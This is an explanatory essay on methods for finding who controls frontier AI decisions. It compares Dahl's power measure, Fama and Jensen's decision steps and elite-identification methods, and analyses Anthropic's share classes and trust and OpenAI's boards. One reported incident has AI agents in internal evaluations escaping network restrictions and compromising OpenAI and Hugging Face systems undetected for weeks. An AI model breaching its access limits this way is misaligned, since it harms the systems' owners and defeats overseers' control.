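# Finding out who controls frontier AI decisions: formal positions compared with executives' own accounts

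## What controlling a frontier AI decision means, and four ways to find who does

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that companies build on them. A few firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train these models. People inside those firms decide when a training run begins, who may use the finished model and which projects get the chips. These people are hard to identify because the firms publish only part of their internal rules and reorganise often. Most of the methods for identifying them come from outside the AI field. Sociologists and political scientists argued in the 1950s and 1960s over who ran American cities, and in the 1980s economists described how large organisations divide a single decision among several people.

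In practice, people tend to ask the narrower question of who could stop a particular training run or release. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) put this question to everyone who builds, funds, regulates or deploys frontier systems. They don't count anyone who can only recommend a halt, ask for a delay or publish a concern.

Readers can reach different answers about who controls frontier AI decisions, depending on which source they use. Those who start with Anthropic's corporate structure will soon find the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. Those who start with OpenAI's may settle on the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that can require safeguards or halt a release. In a safety framework (the policy in which a developer publishes which model capabilities require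 which safeguards, and who decides), they will probably find a list of job titles, and from interviews they will conclude that the chief executive is in control. They may all have read their sources correctly, because different people can control different decisions. Trustees who can replace directors don't necessarily help decide whether a model ships next week, and the officer who approves the release may have no say over chips.

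### Which decision

Saying that someone has control means little without saying what they control. Dahl made this point about presidents and senators in *The Concept of Power* (1957). He argued that saying one person has power over another conveys almost nothing unless we also say what the power rests on, how the holder uses it, how strong it is, and which responses it can bring about. He called the range of responses scope. In an AI company, at least five decisions differ enough in scope that we need to ask who controls each one separately.

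- **Starting, scaling or halting a training run.** A run can occupy a large share of a company's chips for weeks or months. Someone with no power to launch one may still be able to end it.
- **Internal deployment**, which is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Outsiders see least of this, and it can do harm outside the building. As Rosenbacke and colleagues relate from a brief by a United Nations scientific panel, agents in OpenAI's internal training and security evaluations got past network restrictions between May and July 2026 and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
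- **Public release**, including who gets access, with which limits, and whether the company later withdraws the model.
- **Dividing compute.** Compute is the chips, data centres and chip time that a company uses to train and run its models. Every hour that goes to serving customers is an hour that research or safety testing does not get.
- **Signing compute contracts.** These fix what there will be to divide in later years. The news outlet The Information, which Rosenbacke and colleagues cite, put Anthropic's agreements over the eleven months to August 2026 at up to 517 billion dollars, much of it in commitments that stretch years ahead.

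Each of these involves many smaller decisions. *Who Can Say No?* describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and its examples of earlier ones are routine: which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run, and which incidents to class as minor. The person who classed an incident as minor may have effectively decided the release before the official approver reviewed it.

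### Four steps in one decision

Each of the five decisions can also be broken into steps. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) identifies four, to explain why organisations survive when the people who run them do not bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions. Initiation is making proposals, ratification is choosing which ones to carry out, implementation is carrying them out, and monitoring is measuring how well the decision-makers performed and allocating rewards. The same people usually handle initiation and implementation, so the paper groups these as decision management. It groups ratification and monitoring as decision control.

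A hypothetical release shows how different people can control different steps of a decision. The head of product proposes that the company launch its new model in June, to all paying customers, with the coding tools switched on. This is initiation, and it already rules out a small trial with the tools off, because nobody proposed one. The chief executive approves the launch, and the company's safety framework requires a safety officer to approve it too, so two people share ratification. The head of infrastructure then puts the model on the servers. She decides to open access to a tenth of customers first and widen it over a fortnight, a choice nobody above her thought to make. Three months later, a committee of the board reads the incident reports and decides whether the executives did well and whether that will affect their pay. Newspapers reported in June that the chief executive released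 the model, but his only part was to share ratification with the safety officer.

Fama and Jensen used "monitoring" to mean measuring managers' performance. At an AI company, this step must also include watching the model after release. Different people often do these two jobs, and an outsider should look for both.

The scheme is most useful for spotting where one person carries out several steps. Fama and Jensen define separation as no individual having exclusive management and control rights over the same decision. An executive who proposes a training run, approves it, directs it and then reports on how it went has no check inside the company, whatever the organisation chart looks like. The board is supposed to provide that check at the top. In Fama and Jensen's account, boards always have the power to hire, fire and pay senior managers and to ratify and monitor important decisions, though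 they delegate most of the management and much of the control. Fama and Jensen noticed that one chief executive seemed to dominate some companies, but they thought this more often reflected skill in working with the control system than success in suppressing it. They pointed out that the financial press regularly reports boards removing such executives. OpenAI's board removed its chief executive in November 2023, but he was back within days, which suggests that a board's right to dismiss a chief executive can be real and still not determine who controls the company.

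In the same paper, Fama and Jensen call an organisation complex when knowledge that is hard to pass from one person to another is scattered among people at every level. They expect such organisations to delegate decisions to the people who have that knowledge. They even think it natural that the most influential members of a corporate board are its inside managers, who know the business. A company training a frontier model looks complex in this sense. If only four people understand why a training run has become unstable, a director who ratifies its continuation has to rely on what those four chose to tell her.

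None of this was written about AI. The theory explains why certain arrangements survive, but it cannot show who prevailed in a particular firm on a particular day. A reader can still use the four steps as a checklist without accepting the economics behind them.

### How much difference one person makes

Someone can hold a step in a decision without affecting the outcome. Dahl's 1957 paper offers a way to say how much effect a person has. He begins from the intuition that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A policeman who sends American drivers down a side street has power over them, but a man on a street corner who commands them to keep to the right does not, because they would have kept right anyway.

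To turn this into a quantity, Dahl compares two probabilities. Let x be the response of interest. Then p₁ is the probability of x if A acts, and p₂ is the probability of x if A does not. The amount of A's power, which he labels M after the German *Macht*, is the difference:

M = P(x | A acts) − P(x | A does not act) = p₁ − p₂

In one of his examples, a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a 99% chance if his professor threatens to fail him. The professor's power over whether the student reads the book, M, is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.98. When the probabilities are equal, M is zero and there is no power relation. M is negative when a request makes the action less likely, as in his example of a father who asks his son to mow the lawn and the son reliably goes swimming instead.

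Now let x be the release of a particular model this quarter. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the chance of release is 0.9 if the chief executive pushes for it and 0.2 if she leaves it alone. Her power over the outcome is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. An adviser also favours the release. The chance is 0.9 with his backing and 0.85 without it, so his power is 0.05. A common mistake is to judge influence by how often a person ends up on the winning side. That measure would rank the adviser level with the chief executive, because the release happens nine times in ten when either of them supports it.

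Measuring the power to stop something takes a slightly longer calculation. In his study of the United States Senate, Dahl allowed a senator to work for a bill, work against it or do nothing, and he measured support and opposition separately against doing nothing. The invented company's safety officer has the same three options. The chance of release is 0.9 if she backs it, 0.85 if she keeps quiet and 0.25 if she objects. Her support adds 0.9 − 0.85 = 0.05, and her opposition takes away 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60. Her influence looks similar to the adviser's when she agrees but is nearly as large as the chief executive's when she objects. A researcher who studied only the releases that went ahead smoothly would miss the effect of her opposition.

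An outsider could hardly ever calculate M for a real executive. Dahl could not do it properly even for the Senate, where votes are public. He and two colleagues ranked 34 senators over the years 1946 to 1954, but no systematic record existed of what each senator did before a vote, so they had to treat the vote itself as a sign of it. As a result, a senator who guesses which way the majority will go and votes accordingly, whom Dahl calls a chameleon, comes out at the top of the ranking without influencing anyone. Companies have chameleons too, and they make far fewer comparable decisions than the Senate holds votes. Dahl argued that the definition still supplies a standard, because a researcher who has to use a cruder measure at least knows what is wrong with it. That seems right. For AI companies, the measure works best as a way to ask what would have happened had the person stayed silent.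 The useful evidence will come from occasions when the person objected, changed sides or was away.

Dahl adds two checks that take much less work. First, influence requires a connection between people, so an executive who had no contact with a decision or with those who made it can be ruled out. Second, the person with influence must act before the person they influence. Dahl imagines a firm, the XYZ Corporation, whose president announces new policies and gets instant compliance from the top officials. An investigation then finds that every one of those policies came to him first from the head of sales. Dated evidence of who raised each policy can therefore contradict what an organisation chart suggests about who controls decisions.

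Dahl also cautions in the same paper that there is no general way to add up power across different kinds of response. He can get ten students to an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police can stop about half the students who park near his office from overstaying, but he doubts that the question of who has more power has an answer. Lists of the most powerful people in AI mostly ignore this problem, though there is no sensible total for someone who dominates release decisions but has little say over compute.

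### Control as the ability to stop in time

Dahl's measure doesn't account for what power is used for, so an executive who can force a reckless launch scores as highly as one who can prevent it. Rosenbacke and colleagues set a more demanding standard, under which control belongs to people and institutions that an outsider can name. These people and institutions must be able to notice that something is seriously wrong, contest the decision, and block, halt or limit the action while doing so can still change the outcome. They must also answer for failing to use that capacity when they should have. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish this institutional control from technical control, which concerns whether anyone can actually monitor or shut down the system. A company could have a reliable way to shut down a system but nobody with the authority to use it.

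The chief executive with M = 0.7 meets this definition only if she hears of a serious problem before the release becomes irreversible and faces consequences if she ignores it. The first condition fails more easily than one might expect. In the OpenAI incident, by the panel's account, engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody grasped its wider significance until an audit in July. For those two months, people with full formal authority to intervene didn't know enough to use it.

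*Who Can Say No?* also sets a bar for what counts as an answer. A checkable answer contains:

- an identifiable decision owner, meaning a person with defined authority and not a committee, a function or a title;
- a date on which the arrangement came into force, or will;
- a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions people challenged and how many changed as a result;
- a stop that someone has used, or tested under independent observation, or else an honest statement that neither has happened.

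"The board oversees safety" fails all four tests. An answer would pass if it included the officer's name, the date she received the right to halt a run, the number of launches that changed after she objected, and an acknowledgement that she had not yet halted anything.

The paper is a proposal, and three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends. Two of its requirements also call for caution. Its insistence on a single person as owner is hard to reconcile with Fama and Jensen's view that placing the top control rights in a group helps keep any one manager from holding all the control. If a board committee actually decides by vote, an accurate finding would list the committee, its members and how they voted. Naming the chair as the owner would be false precision. The paper also requires a stop authority that someone has exercised, and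 calls an untested one "a claim, not a fact". But a veto can work without being used if people who expect a refusal never bring the proposal, so it is safest to treat the strength of an unused veto as unknown.

### Positions, reputations, decisions

Three methods for finding out who is powerful come from the mid-century debate over who held power in American cities and American government. G. William Domhoff, who took part in that debate and criticized Dahl's conclusions, sums up each method as a question in *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy*: who sits in positions of authority, who stands out as powerful, and who wins.

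The positional method is to identify who holds the top posts. Its classic example is *The Power Elite* (1956) by the sociologist C. Wright Mills. According to *Studying Power* (Scott, 2012), Mills held that individuals have no significant power without their positions, so he used documents to list the occupants of the top posts in business, politics and the military. For business, he took the two or three leading posts in each of the hundred or so largest corporations, along with everyone worth 30 million dollars or more. For an AI company, the method means using documents to find out who holds the votes, board seats and decision rights (written entitlements to propose, approve, veto, carry out or review a decision).

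Two researchers who use the same documents and selection rules should produce the same list, so Hoffmann-Lange (2018), in *Methods of Elite Identification*, credits the method with high reliability. She also lists what it misses. Some people may hold a post and never use its powers. Others have influence because they are well informed, well connected or good at bargaining, and a list of posts will not show them. The researcher must also decide where to draw the boundary, which can affect the findings, as two studies of New Haven, Connecticut, in nearly the same period show. Dahl compared 231 families prominent in local society with 238 leading business figures and found only 24 people in both groups. Domhoff, in *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, defined the first group by membership of three social clubs and the second by a network of interlocking companies and law firms. Of the 319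 directors and law partners in his network, 56 per cent belonged to at least one of the clubs.

The reputational method looks for people who stand out as powerful. Floyd Hunter introduced it in *Community Power Structure* (1953), a study of Atlanta. According to Scott, Hunter asked informants in leading organisations to name leaders in business, government, civic affairs and society. A panel of judges cut the lists to a top ten for each field, and the 40 people with the most votes became his community influentials. None of them were African American. Hunter suspected that his informants were unable or unwilling to recognise those who did hold power, so he added a separate study of the city's black community. Scott concludes that the method yields the panel members' images of power.

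Dahl objected to the wording of Hunter's question. Hunter asked which ten of forty leaders people would choose to decide a project before the community, but never asked whether the ten would be the same for taxes, schools and attracting a new industry. Wording matters for AI companies too. Most former employees will name the chief executive if asked who runs the company, but their answers may vary more if asked who could have delayed a particular model by a month. Hoffmann-Lange is generally critical of asking people who has power, but thinks the method makes sense when respondents talk about their own organisation or decisions they took part in.

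The decisional method identifies who wins by reconstructing actual decisions to see who started, changed or blocked them. Dahl developed it in New Haven and published the results in *Who Governs?* (1961). He used interviews, observation and documents to trace particular decisions in urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations. He defined direct influence as successfully initiating or vetoing a proposal, which comes close to Fama and Jensen's initiation and to the power to reject proposals that is part of their ratification.

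Hoffmann-Lange reports that Dahl identified 50 top leaders in New Haven. Only three had successfully initiated or vetoed policies in more than one area. Another 20 had influenced more than one decision within a single area, and the remaining 27 had influenced just one decision. Among 1,063 lesser participants, whom Dahl called sub-leaders, 32 (about 3 per cent) had been active in more than one area. Influence was so specialised that it surprised people who expected a small clique to control everything.

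Those figures are a good reason to investigate the five AI decisions one at a time, but they don't predict the results. A company has a chief executive with authority over all five, and even in New Haven, Scott reports, the people centrally involved in more than one area were elected politicians. More overlap is therefore likely in a company than in a city, though how much more is not yet known.

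In the 1960s, the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that the decisional method can study only decisions that someone took, so it misses the power to keep issues from being decided at all. If nobody proposes a safety test because someone made proposing it seem pointless, the method won't show who that was. Researchers may also lack access to the people involved, or discount what those people tell them. Dahl later shared his interview transcripts with Domhoff, who found that an employee of New Haven's redevelopment agency had said nothing happened in town without the support of the First New Haven National Bank. Dahl's assistant had noted that it sounded like a quote from Hunter. Drawing on such interviews, and on archives that Dahl did not use or could not see, Domhoff argues that business and Yale University had far more influence than *Who Governs?* allowed.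 One employee's opinion is weak evidence about the bank, but it does suggest that even a careful reconstruction depends on which witnesses the investigator is willing to believe.

### What people say about their own part

The fourth kind of evidence is self-reported influence, which is what a person says about their own part in, or power over, a decision. It belongs in its own category because AI executives supply so much of it. It differs from reputation because the speaker has a stake in the answer. An executive may want to look decisive to investors and recruits, and may prefer to look constrained in front of a regulator or a court. But the same executive knows things no document will show, such as which alternatives came up, who argued against the plan and when the matter was really settled.

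Executives' accounts can be honest and still mislead. The president of Dahl's XYZ Corporation could truthfully say that he decided every new policy, even if the head of sales truthfully said that every one was her idea, because they would be describing different steps. An account can also mislead when readers mistake its scope. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, leaders of the largest AI companies said in September 2026 that the pace of progress was too fast and that none of them could slow it alone. The same paper observes that each company can slow its own work, so readers should not take this statement about the industry as a denial of control over the speaker's own training runs.

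An account can include claims about events and claims about weight. Other people or records can confirm an event, such as "I raised it at the meeting in March." But "It was my call" is a claim about weight, in effect about the size of M, and the speaker knows no better than anyone else what would have happened otherwise.

### Formal and real authority

Most of the disagreements between these kinds of evidence come from the difference between formal and real authority. Formal authority is the recognised right to make or overrule a decision. Real authority is effective control over what is decided, whoever holds that right. The president of the XYZ Corporation has formal authority over policy, but if he accepts whatever the head of sales brings him because he can't judge it, she has the real authority. Economists have since built a formal model of this dependence on a subordinate's information.

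The story of XYZ does not quite settle who has the real authority, though. The head of sales may propose only what she has learned the president likes. The records would still show him approving everything she proposed, but the real authority would be his. Hoffmann-Lange describes the same problem in studies of government, where officials shape their proposals to avoid a veto they can see coming. Disagreements can help distinguish the two cases. If she once pressed for something he plainly disliked, what happened next is better evidence of who had authority than any number of approvals he gave without objection.

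Formal authority matters even when nobody uses it, because it determines who has to be persuaded and who can take the decision back if trust breaks down. It is recorded in charters, contracts and safety frameworks, so it can be identified with the positional method, whereas real authority has to be inferred from what people did.

That suggests an order of work. The researcher first names the decision narrowly enough that it has a date and an outcome, such as the release of a particular model to particular customers rather than "safety policy". The researcher then reads the positions and records who held the formal right at each of the four steps on that date, since the company may have changed its rules since. Next, the researcher collects the accounts, separating what people say about themselves from what others say about them, and noting whether each speaker took part in the decision. Finally,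 the researcher uses the lists of formal holders and claims to reconstruct what happened in time order, paying most attention to objections, delays and reversals. Dahl started from a list of positions in New Haven, and most decisional studies since have done the same, removing people who turn out to have played no part and adding those named in interviews.

The last step is to combine the evidence. In some cities, the three older methods led researchers to much the same people, and a finding is fairly secure when that happens. When the methods disagree, the disagreement can usually be traced to a specific point. For example, if the safety officer holds the written veto but every witness says the chief executive decided, researchers would need to look for an occasion when the officer said no.

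## Reading ownership, voting rights and boards

Shareholders and directors have the highest formal authority in a company, so their powers are the first to record. Three kinds of document describe them. The charter creates the classes of shares and sets out who elects the directors. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must also file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission that describes those rights and names the large shareholders. A company may also have made binding written promises to a regulator, as OpenAI did to the attorney general of California in 2025.

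An outsider can work through them in five steps.

1. Find the document itself, in its latest version. A final prospectus replaces the drafts that reporters wrote about.
2. List every seat on the board, with who can elect and who can remove the person in it.
3. Put economic ownership (a claim on profits and on the value of the company) and votes in separate columns. The same share may carry one without the other.
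4. Follow each vote until it reaches people with names. If the holder is a trust, a foundation or a holding company, find out who decides how it votes.
5. Write down the date on which each rule took effect.

The date of a charter matters because voting rights can change. According to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, Anthropic was asking its shareholders in September 2026 to approve a special class of shares for its founders. On 7 October, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), described a charter that still had no such class. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Anyone studying a release from that August needs the old charter, under which the founders had no special shares.

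### Anthropic's five classes of shares

The prospectus creates five classes of common stock. The table combines descriptions from *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and from two Indian business outlets, NDTV Profit and Financial Express. "General vote" means any matter put to the stockholders as a whole, including the election of directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust does not choose.

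| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company whose members are seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
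| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

The third step is to separate ownership from votes. Financial Express lists the Class A holdings of Anthropic's seven founders as of 30 September 2026. Each has between 241 and 246 million shares, for a total of about 1.7 billion. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a public benefit fund, which implies roughly 17 billion shares in the whole company. Together, the founders therefore own about a tenth of Anthropic, or about 1.4% each. These figures are approximate because the holdings include options, unvested stock awards and, for chief executive Dario Amodei, shares that he votes on behalf of others.

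The owners of a tenth of the company thus have a majority of the general vote, and they could keep it with an even smaller stake. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. According to Lichtenberg, a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F share. Issuing new stock does not dilute that share's vote either, because its weight adjusts to stay at 50.1%.

Amazon and Google have large economic stakes in Anthropic but almost no votes. Whatever leverage they have comes mainly from supplying its computing power.

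### From one share to seven people

Founder LLC's members are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei (Anthropic's president), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote, and a majority decides how Founder LLC votes its share. The news site Protos points out that any four of them can therefore control the general vote.

Protos also noticed that Benjamin Mann is not a member of Founder LLC. He has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, and the company acknowledges in the prospectus that people often call him a co-founder. A researcher who took the list of founders from news articles could easily have assumed, wrongly, that he has a vote.

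The Banzhaf index puts a number on each person's formal voting power. The American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed it in the 1960s as a measure of how often one voter can change a result. To calculate it, list every way the other voters could split between yes and no, and count the splits in which the remaining voter's choice settles the outcome. With n voters,

Banzhaf index = (splits in which the voter is decisive) ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹

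In Anthropic's general vote, Founder LLC has 50.1% and the Class A holders have 49.9%. Founder LLC wins whatever the others do, so it scores 1 and they score zero, however many investors Class A is divided among. Anthropic warns investors in the prospectus that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes.

Inside Founder LLC, a motion needs four of seven votes. A founder is decisive only when exactly three of the other six vote yes. Those six can vote in 2⁶ = 64 ways, and in 20 of these exactly three vote yes. Each founder's index is 20/64, or about 31%.

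This figure is closely related to Dahl's measure M, the difference one person makes to the probability of an outcome. If the other six founders each vote by tossing a fair coin, the motion passes in 42 of 64 cases when the seventh founder votes yes and in 22 of 64 when she votes no, a difference of 20/64 again. The Banzhaf index is therefore what M would be if we knew the voting rule and nothing about the people, so it summarizes formal authority fairly but is a poor guide to real authority. For example, we can't tell from the prospectus whether the Amodei siblings would always vote together. If they did, the pair would be decisive in 20 of 32 splits (62.5%), and each of the other five founders would drop to 8 of 32 (25%).

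The zero for public investors also has an exception. Lichtenberg reports that if no majority of the founders agrees, Founder LLC's share follows the split among Class A votes. Seven founders voting yes or no can't tie, but if one left and wasn't replaced, the remaining six would tie in 20 of the 64 possible combinations of votes. The Class A holders would then decide, so as a body they would in effect be a seventh voter, with the same 31% voting power as each founder. Founders own Class A shares too, so they would still have a say in breaking the tie.

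Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a small Lebanese outlet's account of the final prospectus, adds that the tie rule depends on a quorum and that some decisions inside Founder LLC need more than a simple majority, so four founders are not always enough.

Founders can also lose their membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, according to a Reuters report on the draft filing in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Libnanews explains that if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment. Class A holders would then decide general matters. Another Reuters report, carried by the Utah broadcaster KSL, says that Anthropic's board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which makes it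 harder for a new owner to replace the directors quickly.

### What the trust can do

The general vote elects three of Anthropic's seven directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. The Straits Times reports that the Amodei siblings hold two of the three seats filled by the general vote and that Anthropic had not yet named the third director.

The trust has five seats and had four trustees when Anthropic filed. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Dates matter here too, since Bernanke joined in June 2026 and Stubbs in October.

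Existing trustees choose their successors, according to loops, and each serves a one-year term. Anthropic has not published the trust agreement, so outsiders don't know how the trustees vote among themselves. If a simple majority of five decided, each trustee would be decisive in 6 of the 16 ways the other four could vote, or 37.5%. The agreement might require more than a simple majority to remove a director, which would change that figure.

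The trust's power is also indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, published by the technology publication Popular AI (2026), notes that Anthropic explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. NDTV Profit adds that they cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. They would have to elect directors willing to do it, or replace directors who refused. This is the formal process underlying Amodei's statement that he can be removed. Even if he lost that job, he might stay on the board, because his seat depends on the general vote, which his fellow founders control.

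Holding a majority of board seats also doesn't guarantee a majority of the sitting directors. In early October 2026, loops counted three directors whom the trust had elected: Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. The trust's fourth seat was empty. The other directors were the Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom preferred shareholders had elected. Although the trust held most of the seats, its directors could not have outvoted Amodei and his two colleagues, because the board was split three to three and the charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie. A researcher should check whether the charter adopted at the listing kept the tie-break, and whether the fourth seat was filled on the date in question.

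Committees deserve the same attention. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company and exempts it from some independence rules. KSL reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominations and corporate governance committee. Such committees usually propose board candidates, which is initiation in Fama and Jensen's terms. Both members of the safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Liddell, owe their seats to the trust.

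### Who can overrule the trust

Before the listing, a supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders could terminate the trust and remove the directors it had appointed, according to EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. The piece summarizes research by the law professor Jesse Fried and a co-author, who call this power a kill switch. loops looked for it in the charter and didn't find it. The charter allowed the trust's share to be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the consent of the trust itself and large majorities of several classes. loops concluded that the investors' power must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

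Whether outside investors kept that power after November 2026 is unconfirmed. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees would vote through Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. If this reading is right, some form of the kill switch survived, and Anthropic's own people now have at least a share in it. If the general vote counts towards the required supermajority, outside investors could not reach that threshold without Founder LLC, which can withhold 50.1% of the vote.

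The common summary that founders control the votes and an independent trust controls the board is therefore too simple. thezvi expects the founders largely to run Anthropic for as long as the Class F share lasts, and the trust to take over only once enough of them have left. This is a forecast about who will actually hold authority, but the formal rules give it some support, because trustees who can replace directors are in a weaker position if the managers those directors supervise can help abolish the trust. How much weaker depends on the exact majorities required, so those provisions are the most important to read in the filing itself. thezvi also calls one of the trust's board seats "trickier" than the rest, so the count of four is worth checking there too.

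### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI's structure has fewer parts. In October 2025 it turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company. The Foundation owns only about 26% of it, but appoints and removes every director under the memorandum with California's attorney general, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The investors and employees who own the rest have no vote on who sits on the board, so their Banzhaf index in choosing directors is zero. EIN Presswire reports that the Foundation can also veto major transactions.

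The Foundation's directors, whom Fried and his co-author describe as self-appointed, ultimately control the votes. No shareholder or outside body elects them. At Anthropic, the trustees also choose their successors, but they share the power to choose the company's directors with the founders.

The two OpenAI boards have mostly the same members. Fried and his co-author found that the Foundation had appointed all but one of its own directors to the company's board. As Foundation directors, these people are supposed to judge the performance of the company's board, which includes themselves. Fama and Jensen's separation of management from control is weak here, even though the documents describe two distinct bodies. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the 2025 settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit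 mainly giving out grants. But she worries that people who serve on both boards will find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

Two members of the Foundation's board have no vote on the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, serves only on the Foundation's board, but his committee can halt a release without a vote of the company's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board as an observer. He can hear what management tells the directors and question it, which helps with noticing a problem in time.

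A small group of people, most of them with two roles, holds nearly all the formal power over who manages OpenAI. An outsider would miss this by looking only at ownership, which shows the Foundation as a large minority shareholder, or only at voting rights, which suggest that a charity runs the company.

### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Technology founders often keep most of the votes after selling most of the shares. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Three other frontier developers are owned by companies whose founders have this kind of power, and none of those companies has anything like Anthropic's trust.

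Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, so its formal chain of authority ends with Alphabet's shareholders. Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote, Class B shares carry ten and Class C shares carry none. Larry Page and Sergey Brin own most of Class B and, according to filings up to 2025, together held slightly more than half of all votes, roughly a quarter each. Neither has a majority alone, so if they disagreed, the other shareholders would decide the vote. This gives those shareholders more formal power than Anthropic's shareholders have. Page and Brin can jointly replace the board, but knowing this is little help in finding out who at Google DeepMind approves a training run.

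Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta's shareholder vote because he owns nearly all of its Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. In 2025 he had about 61% of the votes with roughly 13% of the shares, so he could elect or remove every director by himself. He is also chief executive and chairman. In the scheme of four decision steps, he can propose a release, approve it, and choose the directors who judge the result.

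SpaceX now owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models, so anyone with power over SpaceX's board also has power over xAI. The Straits Times reports that SpaceX's stock market listing in 2026 concentrated power in Elon Musk, its chief executive, and contrasts this with Anthropic's plan to spread power among seven people. Voting figures for xAI from before the merger no longer show who controls it. The researcher should instead use the voting figures in SpaceX's prospectus and later filings, and check whether Musk can remove directors without anyone else's support.

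### Do mission directors help?

Anthropic and OpenAI both give power to people whose job is to protect the company's mission. People disagree about how this affects who actually controls the companies.

The argument for such people is that directors elected by investors have reason to favour an early release if it brings in revenue, even when safety tests leave doubts. According to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* (2024), both companies' structures were meant to let them develop AI without having to cut corners for profit. The commercial pressure is well documented. Time quotes Jan Leike, who had just left a senior safety post at OpenAI, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But OpenAI had a mission board throughout his time there, so his complaint also suggests that such a board may not be enough.

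The usual criticism is that mission directors will do too little, and Fried and his co-author accept it. According to EIN Presswire, they reason that these directors have no financial incentive to pursue the mission and face constant pressure from founders, investors and employees who own stock. But Fried and his co-author argue that mission directors may also do too much, because people who answer to nobody can take a drastic step that costs investors a fortune and ends up harming the mission.

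Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to let a group of directors who choose their own successors override it on the brand's social mission. In July 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts, state divestments and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions in market value. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling indefinitely in Israel and the territories it controls, so the directors' intervention made permanent the sales they had wanted to end.

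Fried and his co-author see the same pattern in OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023. Altman returned, directors lost their seats, and senior researchers eventually left to found competitors. This example is less clear because they think the board acted at least partly for safety reasons, whereas Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. If the directors weren't acting for safety, the episode still shows that a mission board can endanger a company, but it is weaker evidence that such boards defeat their own mission.

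The sample is also tiny. Fried and his co-author count three firms with guardians who can override investors, and two of them ended up in a public crisis. At Ben & Jerry's, the directors and Unilever had settled their disputes privately for about two decades before that, so outsiders can't tell how often the directors got their way.

The scholars' preferred remedy is the kill switch, the power to dismiss the trustees. They expect Anthropic's trustees to avoid drastic steps because investors could dismiss them, and they think other companies should copy the arrangement. But fear of dismissal gives trustees another reason to do too little. The remedy also depends on who holds the switch. The scholars wrote before the listing, when investors held it. If founders and employees now hold it, it protects the managers whom the trust's directors supervise rather than the investors.

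Having the right to appoint directors doesn't show a willingness to use it, so an outsider needs separate evidence of each. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, calls Anthropic's reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He adds that the founders helped to choose the first trustees, which could preserve the mission or could cast doubt on the trustees' independence. It is therefore worth researching whether the trustees have ever refused to reappoint a director or left a seat empty because they couldn't agree on a candidate.

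### The missing rule on dangerous releases

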